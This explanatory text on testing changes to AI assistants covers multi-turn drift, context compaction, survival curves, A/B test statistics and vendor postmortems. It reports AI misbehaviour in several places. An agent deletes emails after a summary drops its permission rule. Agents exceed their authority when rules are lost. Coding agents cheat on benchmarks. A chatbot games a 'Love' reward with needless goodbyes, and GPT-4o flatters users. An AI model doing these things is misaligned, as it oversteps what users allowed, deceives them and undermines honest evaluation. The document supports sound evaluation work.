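Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information from a user's past conversations makes models too agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot in one continuous conversation, making an average of 90 requests each on about ten different days. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this history or a short profile based on it. The profiles raised the rate of excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the history or the profile.

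A model can become more agreeable during a conversation even without learning about the user. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the participants made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that had given in to a user often kept agreeing in later turns.

The shop could test memory in two ways. It could give both versions the same saved profiles, which shows how each version uses them and lets the shop pair the results. Or it could let each version write its own profiles over several chats, which also tests what the version saves. Then all the chats with one simulated customer count as a single result, because a bad entry saved in the first chat can affect all the later ones.

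### Summaries and pauses

In compaction, a harness replaces a long history with a summary, which the model itself usually writes. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that agents often compact well before the context window is full, because accuracy falls as the history grows, even when all the relevant information is still there. But anything the summary omits is lost unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

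In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without permission. The agent obeyed until a summary left out that instruction. When the user then asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separated the effect of summarising from the effect of losing rules. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full history or a summary that kept the rules, but they exceeded it in 87% of cases when the summary left the rules out. The study was limited to four areas where violations were common, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. The comparison still shows that the missing rules caused the violations.

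Task scores may not reveal this loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how often coding agents summarised their work. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, probably because the agents could reread their files. But the rules against cheating existed only in the conversation. One benchmark had three such rules, of which the first summary omitted an average of 0.92, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from GPT models writing a larger share of the later summaries, since they summarised often and dropped more rules per summary than Claude did. The lost rules can't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

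Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. For the shop, a rule like "never refund more than £100 without approval" is the kind most at risk. The shop's team could have the harness add such rules back after every summary, then check the summary's text and what the assistant does next.

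A pause can also cause faults, as in the Claude Code example described earlier. While a customer is away, the harness may clear part of the history. Facts the assistant looked up may also go out of date, so a chat resumed the next morning may still contain yesterday's delivery status. The shop can test this by saving a conversation, moving the test clock and order database forward, and continuing copies of the conversation after simulated pauses of a minute, two hours and two days. If the harness has a time limit, the team needs to test pauses shorter and longer than that limit.

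### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift tends to settle at a stable level. At each turn, they measured D, the difference between a model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1. They then fitted

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise

If b is negative, D tends towards −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, and two reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

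The evidence covers only about ten turns, and some of the tests used models playing customers instead of assistants. Noise can also make b negative, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. But *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which examined much longer sessions, also found early drift that stopped growing. It covered 57 real coding sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns. The models' tone had already changed by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and the change then shrank slightly. Compaction neither reset nor increased the change across 169 summaries.

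These findings are compatible with the falling accuracy in *SEQUOR*, because an assistant's tone can change differently from how well it follows a rule. Harm can still accumulate over a conversation after drift levels off. If an assistant makes serious errors at a steady rate of 1% per turn, almost 40% of its 50-turn conversations will contain at least one.

### Comparing versions turn by turn

A survival curve shows the share of conversations still free of error after each turn. Some conversations end early because the customer has what they need, and the Kaplan–Meier method uses the turns they did have:

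S(t) = product over turns j up to t of ( 1 − first errors at turn j / conversations still running without an error at turn j )

The curve assumes that conversations that end early would have had the same later error rate as those that continue. If customers often give up just before the assistant would have made a serious error, the curve is too optimistic. The area under the curve is the average number of turns before the first serious error. With constant error rates of 1% and 0.8% per turn, the shop's versions would average 39.1 and 41.0 turns out of 50.

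The fraction in the formula is the error rate at each turn, called the *hazard*, and it shows when errors happen. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight models 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. Some models had a low, nearly flat hazard, others gave in mostly at the start, and two had both early and late peaks. A five-turn test would have missed the late peaks. To estimate the effect of a change, the study's regression can be written as

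log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = α(t) + β × version

where α(t) lets the error rate vary by turn, version is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the candidate, and β measures the difference between them. A log-rank test, which *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses on conversations, compares whole curves. Both methods can miss a candidate that is better early and worse late, so the team also needs to look at early and late turns separately.

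Error rates by turn can mislead when failing conversations end early. Suppose one in five of the shop's scenarios is hard. In those, the baseline has a 5% chance of an error on each turn and the candidate has a 4% chance. Neither makes an error in the other scenarios.

| Measure | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on turn 1 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Error rate on turn 51, in conversations without an earlier error | 0.09% | 0.13% |
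| Conversations free of error after 50 turns | 81.5% | 82.6% |

Both versions seem to improve over time, but neither improves within any single scenario. The candidate looks worse at turn 51 only because more of its hard conversations have lasted that long. The survival curves rank the versions correctly because they include every conversation from the start. Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversations ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Their later turns therefore came from chatbots that had gone longer without failing, which may hide some of the increase in risk.

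The same problem arises with tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents might have a constant error rate, in which case doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. Ord and others later concluded that the error rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves behind that conclusion could also come from tasks with constant or even rising error rates, if some tasks are harder than others.

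Repeated runs help to distinguish these possibilities. If each scenario has its own constant error rate, the chance that two runs both complete 25 turns without an error equals the chance that one run completes 50. For the shop's baseline, both are 81.5%. If two runs both complete 25 turns more often than one run completes 50, the error rate probably rises within scenarios. The shop can calculate both figures from the same set of 50-turn conversations if it runs each scenario twice. Using separate short and long scenarios would be less reliable. In Zhao's experiments, models were less accurate when asked for twice as many steps, even on the steps that the short and long tasks shared, mainly because the longer tasks came with longer lists to read.

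### Probes at fixed depths

A team can avoid the bias from early endings by asking the same question at set points in a conversation. Asking it within the conversation itself may affect everything that follows, so Ding and colleagues copied each session's history at a given point, asked the question in the copy and then discarded the copy. To separate the effect of the session's content from the effect of its length, they compared the answers with those that followed meaningless text of the same length and structure.

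In one long session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale. Many of the questions were about things like a favourite programming language, which affect tone more than usefulness. The size of the change also depended on the judge. Across all the sessions, five model judges disagreed even about the average direction of the change.

The shop could ask the model about the refund limit after 0, 10, 25 and 50 turns, using questions with known correct answers. Long tests also require less generated text when many questions reuse the same conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated 36 long dialogues per model, cut each one at ten depths, and placed questions from existing tests after every cut. They would have had to generate far more text to give each question a new 100-round conversation.

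If both versions answer from copies of the same conversation, the team can pair the results, but the history contains only one version's earlier replies. The team can therefore also test each version on histories it produced itself. If the candidate does well after the baseline's replies but badly after its own, its earlier replies are probably the cause.

### A few long sessions and many short ones

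The shop might run 1,200 single requests to measure the overall gain and 100 scenarios of up to 50 turns to look for late faults. If the baseline has a steady error rate of 1% per turn, about 17 of its 100 conversations would have their first error after turn 25. If the candidate's rate rose from 1% to 3% after that turn, about 41 of its conversations would, and the test would detect the difference more than 95% of the time. It would detect a rise to 2% about 65% of the time, and a rise to 1.4% only about 20% of the time. Even 100 long sessions can require the model to process about a hundred times as much text as the 1,200 single requests.

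How much a late fault matters depends on how many users get that far:

expected errors per conversation = sum over turns of ( share of real conversations that reach the turn × error rate on that turn )

Suppose the candidate's error rate per turn is 0.2 percentage points lower than the baseline's up to turn 25 and 0.4 points higher afterwards. If the shop's chats average 6 early turns and 0.5 late turns, the candidate makes about one fewer error per 100 chats. In a coding product whose sessions average 20 early turns and 60 late turns, it would make about 20 more errors per 100 sessions.

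Typical session lengths vary widely between products. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, users averaged 2.5 turns according to Jain and colleagues, while the shortest of Ding and colleagues' coding sessions had 28. Length also depends partly on the assistant. In chat logs from people who reported harm, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that some chatbot tactics were associated with conversations twice as long. The shop's existing logs therefore show how long customers talk to the assistant with the old prompt. The shop will learn how long they talk to it with the new prompt only when real customers use it.

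## Live experiments on real users

In a live experiment, or A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the baseline or the candidate, and the team compares the two groups' outcomes. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in what their members want and how they write. If the outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the change caused the difference.

Each customer sees only one version, so the shop can't pair its results. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes about 3,550 unrelated conversations per version, and real gains may be smaller. *Power Analysis Is Essential* (Kohavi, 2026) draws on thousands of experiments at large companies and reports that typical relative gains from design changes are below 1%, and rarely above 2% or 3%. Detecting a 1% relative gain on a 70% pass rate would take about 67,000 conversations per version.

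### Assigning people instead of messages

If the software chose a version separately for each message, the candidate would often continue a conversation that the baseline had started. Neither version would have a long history of its own, so the test would miss most drift. Assigning whole conversations still mixes the versions if the assistant saves facts about the customer. Customers' habits carry over too, since someone who got a useless answer on Monday may ask for a human on Tuesday. The shop therefore needs to keep each customer on one version throughout the test.

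The customer is then also the unit for calculating standard errors. Suppose customers average three conversations during the test, and outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1.4, so the shop needs about 4,970 conversations per version, from about 1,660 customers.

Published tests sometimes ignore the correlation between reactions from the same user. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained two versions of Meta's chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions, a heart emoji users can attach to a reply. They randomly assigned users to one of these versions or a baseline, but calculated the errors as if the million prompts in each group were independent. The milder version raised reactions by 9.7%, with a p-value of 0.034. A design effect of 1.17 would push the p-value above 0.05. If users sent ten prompts each,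 a within-user correlation of 0.02 would be enough to do this. The stronger version's 28% rise would remain significant up to a design effect of about 9.

The simplest fix is to calculate one number per user. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, did this in week-long tests of the model behind Meta's chat characters, usually giving each version 10% of traffic. They measured "breadth", the average of how regularly each user engaged with the product, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

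Depth, the average number of messages per active user, can mislead because a change may affect who engages. Suppose 50 of 100 users send ten messages each, and a new version attracts ten more users who send four each. Depth falls from 10 messages to 9, although nobody uses the product less. If the shop measured satisfaction only in finished chats, a prompt that drove away annoyed customers would seem to raise it. Counting everyone who started a chat avoids this problem.

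### How long a test has to run

Some outcomes take longer to appear than the test lasts. Han and colleagues define retention as being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot, which a one-week test can't measure. Deng, Du and colleagues (2023) describe a milder form of the problem at Airbnb, where people book only after searching and viewing listings. Someone who enters the test on its last day has little time to book. A team can avoid this by following every user for the same length of time after they enter. If the shop enrols customers for two weeks and follows each one for four, the test takes six weeks.

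Effects on retention also tend to be small. *SERM* (2026) reports a test of a search system in which negative feedback fell by 1.2%, but 14-day retention rose by only 0.036% (p = 0.028). If about half of users normally return, measuring retention that precisely takes tens of millions of users per version.

### Checking the results early

Teams running long tests are tempted to check the results early and stop when they seem clear. Suppose the shop checks after each fifth of the data and launches or abandons the candidate at the first p-value below 0.05. If the two prompts are equally good, the shop has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding a difference.

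Five unrelated tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The rate is lower here because each check includes all the earlier data. Let Z be the measured gain divided by its standard error. The values at checks j and k, where k is the later one, have a correlation of √(j/k), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. The false-alarm rate is

1 − P( Z stays between −1.96 and 1.96 at all five checks ) ≈ 14%

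With ten checks it is about 19%.

Group sequential tests allow a planned number of checks by raising the threshold for Z. The two classic versions bear the names of the statisticians who designed them:

| Check | Ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| Second | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| Third | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| Fourth | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
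| Fifth | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming method makes it very hard to stop at the first check but leaves the final threshold almost unchanged, so it suits a team that expects to run most tests to the end.

Always-valid tests, which *Always Valid Inference* (2015) brought to A/B testing, go further and let a team check results at any moment, as PACE does for test items. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and checked it after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values gave far too many false alarms, while always-valid p-values kept the false-alarm rate below 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial service at Adobe that uses this approach. The drawback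 of always-valid tests is that they reserve part of the error allowance for checks after the team's deadline, which never happen.

*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a group sequential test, designed for Meta, that keeps the usual threshold on the last day. From the fifth day on, the test estimates the probability that the final result will pass that threshold. The team launches the change if the probability is high enough and abandons it if the probability is low enough. Abandoning weak candidates early removes some false alarms that would have come on the last day, which offsets those added by early launches. The guaranteed limit on false alarms therefore no longer holds if a team keeps testing a change after the probability has fallen low enough to abandon it.

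The method also allows for the same users returning each day. The effective number of independent days after t days is

t² / ( sum of the correlations between every pair of days, including each day with itself )

If results on any two days have a correlation of 0.3, a week of data provides as much information as 2.5 independent days, and two weeks provide only as much as 2.9. Across about 2,000 experiments, including comparisons of a version with itself, Perini and colleagues' stopping rule would have ended the tests after 8.0 days on average instead of 14. But the rule's target false-alarm rate was 10%, and a test that ends on day 8 provides little evidence about retention in the second week.

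Checking for harm needs a different rule. If the shop uses early checks only to decide whether to withdraw the new prompt, checking every hour can't increase its chance of launching a bad one, but it will sometimes lead the shop to discard a good one.

### Why launched changes disappoint

A company that launches only changes with significant gains will overstate what they achieved. Let σ be the standard error of one experiment, a the true gain, c the measured gain needed for a launch, and φ the height of the standard bell curve. Counting a change that the team doesn't launch as zero, each experiment adds an expected overstatement of

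σ × φ( (c − a) / σ )

Suppose the shop runs 20 experiments in a year, each with a true gain of 1 point and a standard error of 1 point, and launches any change with a measured gain above 1.96 points. On average, it will launch about 3.4 changes, for a total true gain of about 3.4 points, but the measured gains of those changes will add up to about 8.4 points.

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied this error in company totals and proposed a correction. It is a plug-in estimate, which uses the measured gains in place of the unknown true ones. The shop would estimate the overstatement for each of the 20 experiments, including those it didn't launch, and subtract the sum from its total. In this example, that removes about 4.5 of the 5.0 excess points on average. If none of the changes had any effect, the correction would subtract about 2.2 points, although the real excess would be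 1.2. The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the corrected total.

This correction applies to totals, not to single changes. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, shrink each measured gain towards zero:

corrected gain = measured gain × v / (v + σ²), where v = (measured gain² + τ) / 4

Here τ is the variance of true gains, estimated from earlier experiments. If τ is 1, the shop's measured gain of 2.5 points shrinks to 1.6, closer to the true gain of 1.0. Very large gains hardly shrink, which preserves real breakthroughs but also gross errors.

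No correction works best in every case. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found that methods that choose a version on one part of the data and measure its effect on another had the least bias when versions were nearly alike, while the uncorrected estimate did best when one version was clearly ahead. Repeating the experiment with new users is more reliable, when a team can do it. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) repeated experiments on website design changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per experiment. All eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one in the opposite direction.

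### Adjusting for earlier behaviour

Much of the noise in a live test comes from lasting differences between users. Someone who sent 200 messages last week will probably send many this week with either version. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) credits a 2013 paper by Deng and others with using data from before an experiment to remove some of this noise. If Y is a user's outcome and X the same user's earlier behaviour, then

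adjusted outcome = Y − θ × ( X − average X ), where θ = Cov(Y, X) / Var(X)

The variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times its old value, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected X, so the adjustment doesn't bias the estimated gain. This holds only if X is measured before the test, because the change could affect anything measured later.

If weekly use of a writing assistant has a correlation of 0.7 with use the week before, adjusting for the earlier week means the team needs only about half as many users. For the shop, a correlation of 0.2 between a customer's past and present outcomes would reduce the variance by only 4%, and new customers have no history to adjust for.

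### When the outcomes disagree

A precise result is useful only if the outcome measures something the team wants. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions because users who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to return. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies given a Love reaction was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. But people who enjoy the chatbot may both give more Love reactions and return, so this doesn't show that earning more of them makes users stay.

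The results of the training give reason for doubt. The weights show how strongly the training rewarded predicted Love reactions:

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness, as scored by a model | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a chat, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The helpfulness scores come from a model trained on annotators' choices, so they don't prove that users found the replies less useful. The hearts are only weak evidence that users found them more useful, because the 28% rise is from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies.

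A new version can also win side-by-side comparisons and still be used less. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies. On prompts from real users, it scored the twelfth version of their chat model higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The unusually high win rate was one warning before launch, and another was that the new version won only 43.7% of comparisons on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep the win rate below 65%, a limit based mainly on this one failure.

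Seven of the eight versions they launched did increase engagement, and other measures sometimes rise with it. In a month-long test in *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), ordering listings with a language model raised the click rate by 5.3%, and scheduled property visits also rose. Measures are less likely to agree when a model has been trained to improve one of them. Han and colleagues' reward model had predicted changes in Love reactions across ten earlier chatbots with a correlation of 0.95, but none of those chatbots had been trained to raise its scores.

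More engagement isn't always an improvement. A customer of the shop may write more because the assistant keeps misunderstanding them. Nie and colleagues found that users often don't give a thumbs-up after a clarifying question but do after a friendly goodbye, so a prompt that checks the order number first could get fewer thumbs-ups while preventing wrong refunds. OpenAI later withdrew a GPT-4o update that had passed its A/B test.

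Task completion is the best main outcome for the shop. The shop could count a chat as successful if the order database shows the right action and the customer doesn't return with the same problem within a week. Before the test, the team would choose this outcome and set limits on complaints, cost and requests for a human.

### Shadow traffic and staged rollout

Before any customer sees the candidate, the shop can run it on shadow traffic. The candidate receives copies of real requests, and the team records its replies without sending them. This reveals crashes, slow replies, high costs and kinds of request missing from the test set. Both versions answer the same requests, so the team can again pair their results. Any tool that changes data must work on a copy of the database, or the candidate could issue a second refund.

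Shadow traffic can't show how customers respond to the candidate. It also has the same weakness as replaying recorded chats, because after the first message the candidate is continuing conversations that the baseline shaped.

In a staged rollout, the team gives the candidate to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a fault, but small stages reveal only common faults. If the shop has 1,000 chats a day and gives the candidate 10% of them, a fault that affects one chat in 1,000 will take about 30 days to have a 95% chance of occurring at least once, compared with six days at 50%. The team may also fail to recognise the fault when it occurs.

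Changing each prompt's share of traffic during the experiment can distort the comparison. Suppose the candidate and baseline prompts both succeed in 80% of chats on Friday and 60% on Saturday, when requests are harder. Total traffic is the same on both days, but the candidate handles 10% of chats on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Over both days, the candidate succeeds in 63% of its chats and the baseline in 73%, though they are equally good. The team can avoid this distortion by comparing the prompts within each day and then averaging the differences.

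### What a team should not test on users

A live test is the wrong way to measure a harm the team already suspects. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations with people in crisis, and a change might double that rate. Detecting the increase with 80% power would take about 23,500 such conversations per version. If the change did double the rate, about 24 more conversations would contain a dangerous reply during the test than if everyone had kept the old version.

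Simulated users, expert review and replayed conversations can test such behaviour without exposing anyone to it. Under Meta's safety process for its chat characters, a model must pass automated tests and adversarial review before release. Both of the versions that Han and colleagues trained had scored lower on safety than the baseline before real users received them, although the researchers describe safety as largely maintained. A team with similar results should find out which replies got worse before running a live test. Users haven't agreed to the risk just because they were randomly assigned to make the comparison fair.

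## Reports on releases whose faults the tests missed

Companies sometimes test a change, release it and then have to withdraw it because it made the system worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such episodes, involving a newly trained model, the servers that run a model, and the harness of a coding agent.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through testing.

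OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model and tests that. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of each change's effect.

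An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. With one new signal, the honest reply still scores 0.4 points higher overall, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, so training makes flattery more common.

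Statisticians call the part of a combined effect that the separate effects don't explain an *interaction*:

interaction = gain from A and B together − gain from A alone − gain from B alone

If the shop's new prompt gains 3 points alone, a new refund tool gains 2 points alone, and the two together gain 1 point, the interaction is −4 points. To measure it, the shop has to test four versions, which are the baseline, each change alone, and both together. If their scores have independent errors of equal size, measuring the interaction with the same precision as a comparison of two versions takes twice as many items and four times as many attempts in total. To decide whether to release both changes, though, the shop only has to compare the combined version with the baseline.

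OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI decided the users' reaction outweighed the testers' doubts.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because the new reward came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also among the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests. Similarly, Han and colleagues trained their chatbot to earn hearts and then counted hearts to evaluate it.

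By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A sycophancy test of the combined model would probably have caught the fault. Users in the test could describe bad plans and ask for an opinion, and a grader would check whether the model pointed out the problems. Testing each change separately might have shown only small increases in sycophancy. OpenAI later began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

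### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

A system can get worse even when nobody changes the model or the prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs in the software that ran Claude on its servers.

From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a longer context window that Anthropic had not yet released. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many poor replies while others noticed nothing.

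Meanwhile, a configuration error on 25 August made some models occasionally produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply.

Another bug appeared when Anthropic removed a workaround. Its engineers had added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. They removed it in late August 2025, after fixing what they believed was the cause. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when engineers switched on debugging tools.

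Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and released changes to small groups first. None of this revealed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Averaging over all requests makes a routing fault very hard to see. Suppose the shop's assistant passes 70% of requests on the right servers and 35% on the wrong ones:

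| Comparison | Difference in pass rate | Requests needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 0.28 points | About 420,000 |
| Before and after, 16% misrouted | 5.6 points | About 1,100 |
| Right servers and wrong servers | 35 points | About 30 |

Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. These tests have to cover each kind of server separately to catch a fault as rare as this one was in early August. The stray characters barely change an average score, but a simple program can search for them, and Anthropic added one to its release process. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software.

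Users had begun complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. It confirmed that a software update had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints like these users' often turn out to be unfounded.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the product around the model:

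| Change | In force | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions on the default setting |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sessions with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Internal tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, yet most of them stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. A live experiment with randomly assigned defaults could have measured both the time saved and the loss in quality.

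The loss of reasoning came from an attempt to make resumed sessions cheaper and faster. The harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour or more. Instead, it did so on every later request in that session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. The agent kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

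This fault got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An experiment running only inside the company made the fault harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build, but that might not have exposed this fault.

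A test of resumed sessions would have been more direct, provided it covered the different ways customers ran the program and continued for several turns. The first request after a pause would have looked the same with or without the bug, because the harness was meant to clear the reasoning at that point. The simplest check, which needs no grader, is a program that records what the harness sends to the model and confirms that new reasoning builds up again after the pause.

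Anthropic called such sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the report and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. One heavy user may not be typical, but a company can check its logs to see how often customers resume old sessions before deciding what to test.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The instruction to write less limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more. It passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7. During the later investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

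This method is called *ablation*. For each line,

effect of the line = score with the full prompt − score with that line removed

A 20-line prompt requires 21 versions. The shop usually uses 1,200 items to detect a 3-point difference, so testing every version takes 25,200 attempts. With so many tests, some false alarms are likely, and the team needs to retest any suspicious line on new items.

Anthropic gave no item counts or confidence intervals for its 3% drop, which appeared in only one of its tests. Both models had similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Withdrawing a line about reply length also has little downside, so it was reasonable to act on fairly weak evidence.

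Removing one line at a time can miss the effect of overlapping instructions. If two lines both ask for short replies, deleting either one alone may change nothing, so a team should also try removing related lines together. Anthropic found that its instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so adding the same line to an older prompt might have shown no problem. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and plans gradual rollouts for changes that could lower quality.

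### Why the complaints looked like normal variation

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different sessions, caused different symptoms and overlapped in time. One was active at first, two from 26 March, one again from 7 April, none from 10 April and one from 16 April. Anyone looking for the day quality fell would have found several dates that partly matched.

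Combining all the feedback hides a fault that affects few sessions. Suppose a product has 1,000 sessions a day and 2% of them normally lead to a complaint. A fault then doubles that rate in the 10% of sessions that users resume after a pause. Over two weeks, expected complaints rise from 280 to 308. Chance alone gives this total a standard deviation of about 17, so the rise would be easy to dismiss. Among resumed sessions, complaints rise from 28 to 56, which is more than five standard deviations above normal. Real complaints vary more than this calculation assumes, because people also complain after reading about other people's problems.

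To make this comparison, a team has to record the software version, settings, server and session history behind each complaint. OpenAI's Codex team built a system to do this in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team traced individual complaints to the machine that had handled the session. The team also tested each type of hardware and removed some older machines that had slight problems.

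The team found no single large fault. One bug made the agent switch languages in the middle of a reply, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests of two months of prompt changes found no harm. Results got worse the more times the agent summarised its history within a session, and a growing share of sessions used these summaries. Average quality could therefore have fallen without any new fault. Salle and colleagues later found little loss of this kind in the task scores of newer coding agents, so the size of the effect probably depends on the agent and the task.

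The Codex team also moved all OpenAI staff to the same set-up as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off for particular users. Sixty flags allow about a billion billion combinations, so staff and customers can easily end up using versions that nobody has tested.

### A habit that grew over several releases

Some changes build up too gradually to show up in a comparison with the previous release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly used goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but the habit didn't seem alarming at the time.

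OpenAI later traced much of the models' habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured replies with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Some of the models' replies then became training data for later models, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality before releasing GPT-5.5, but that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

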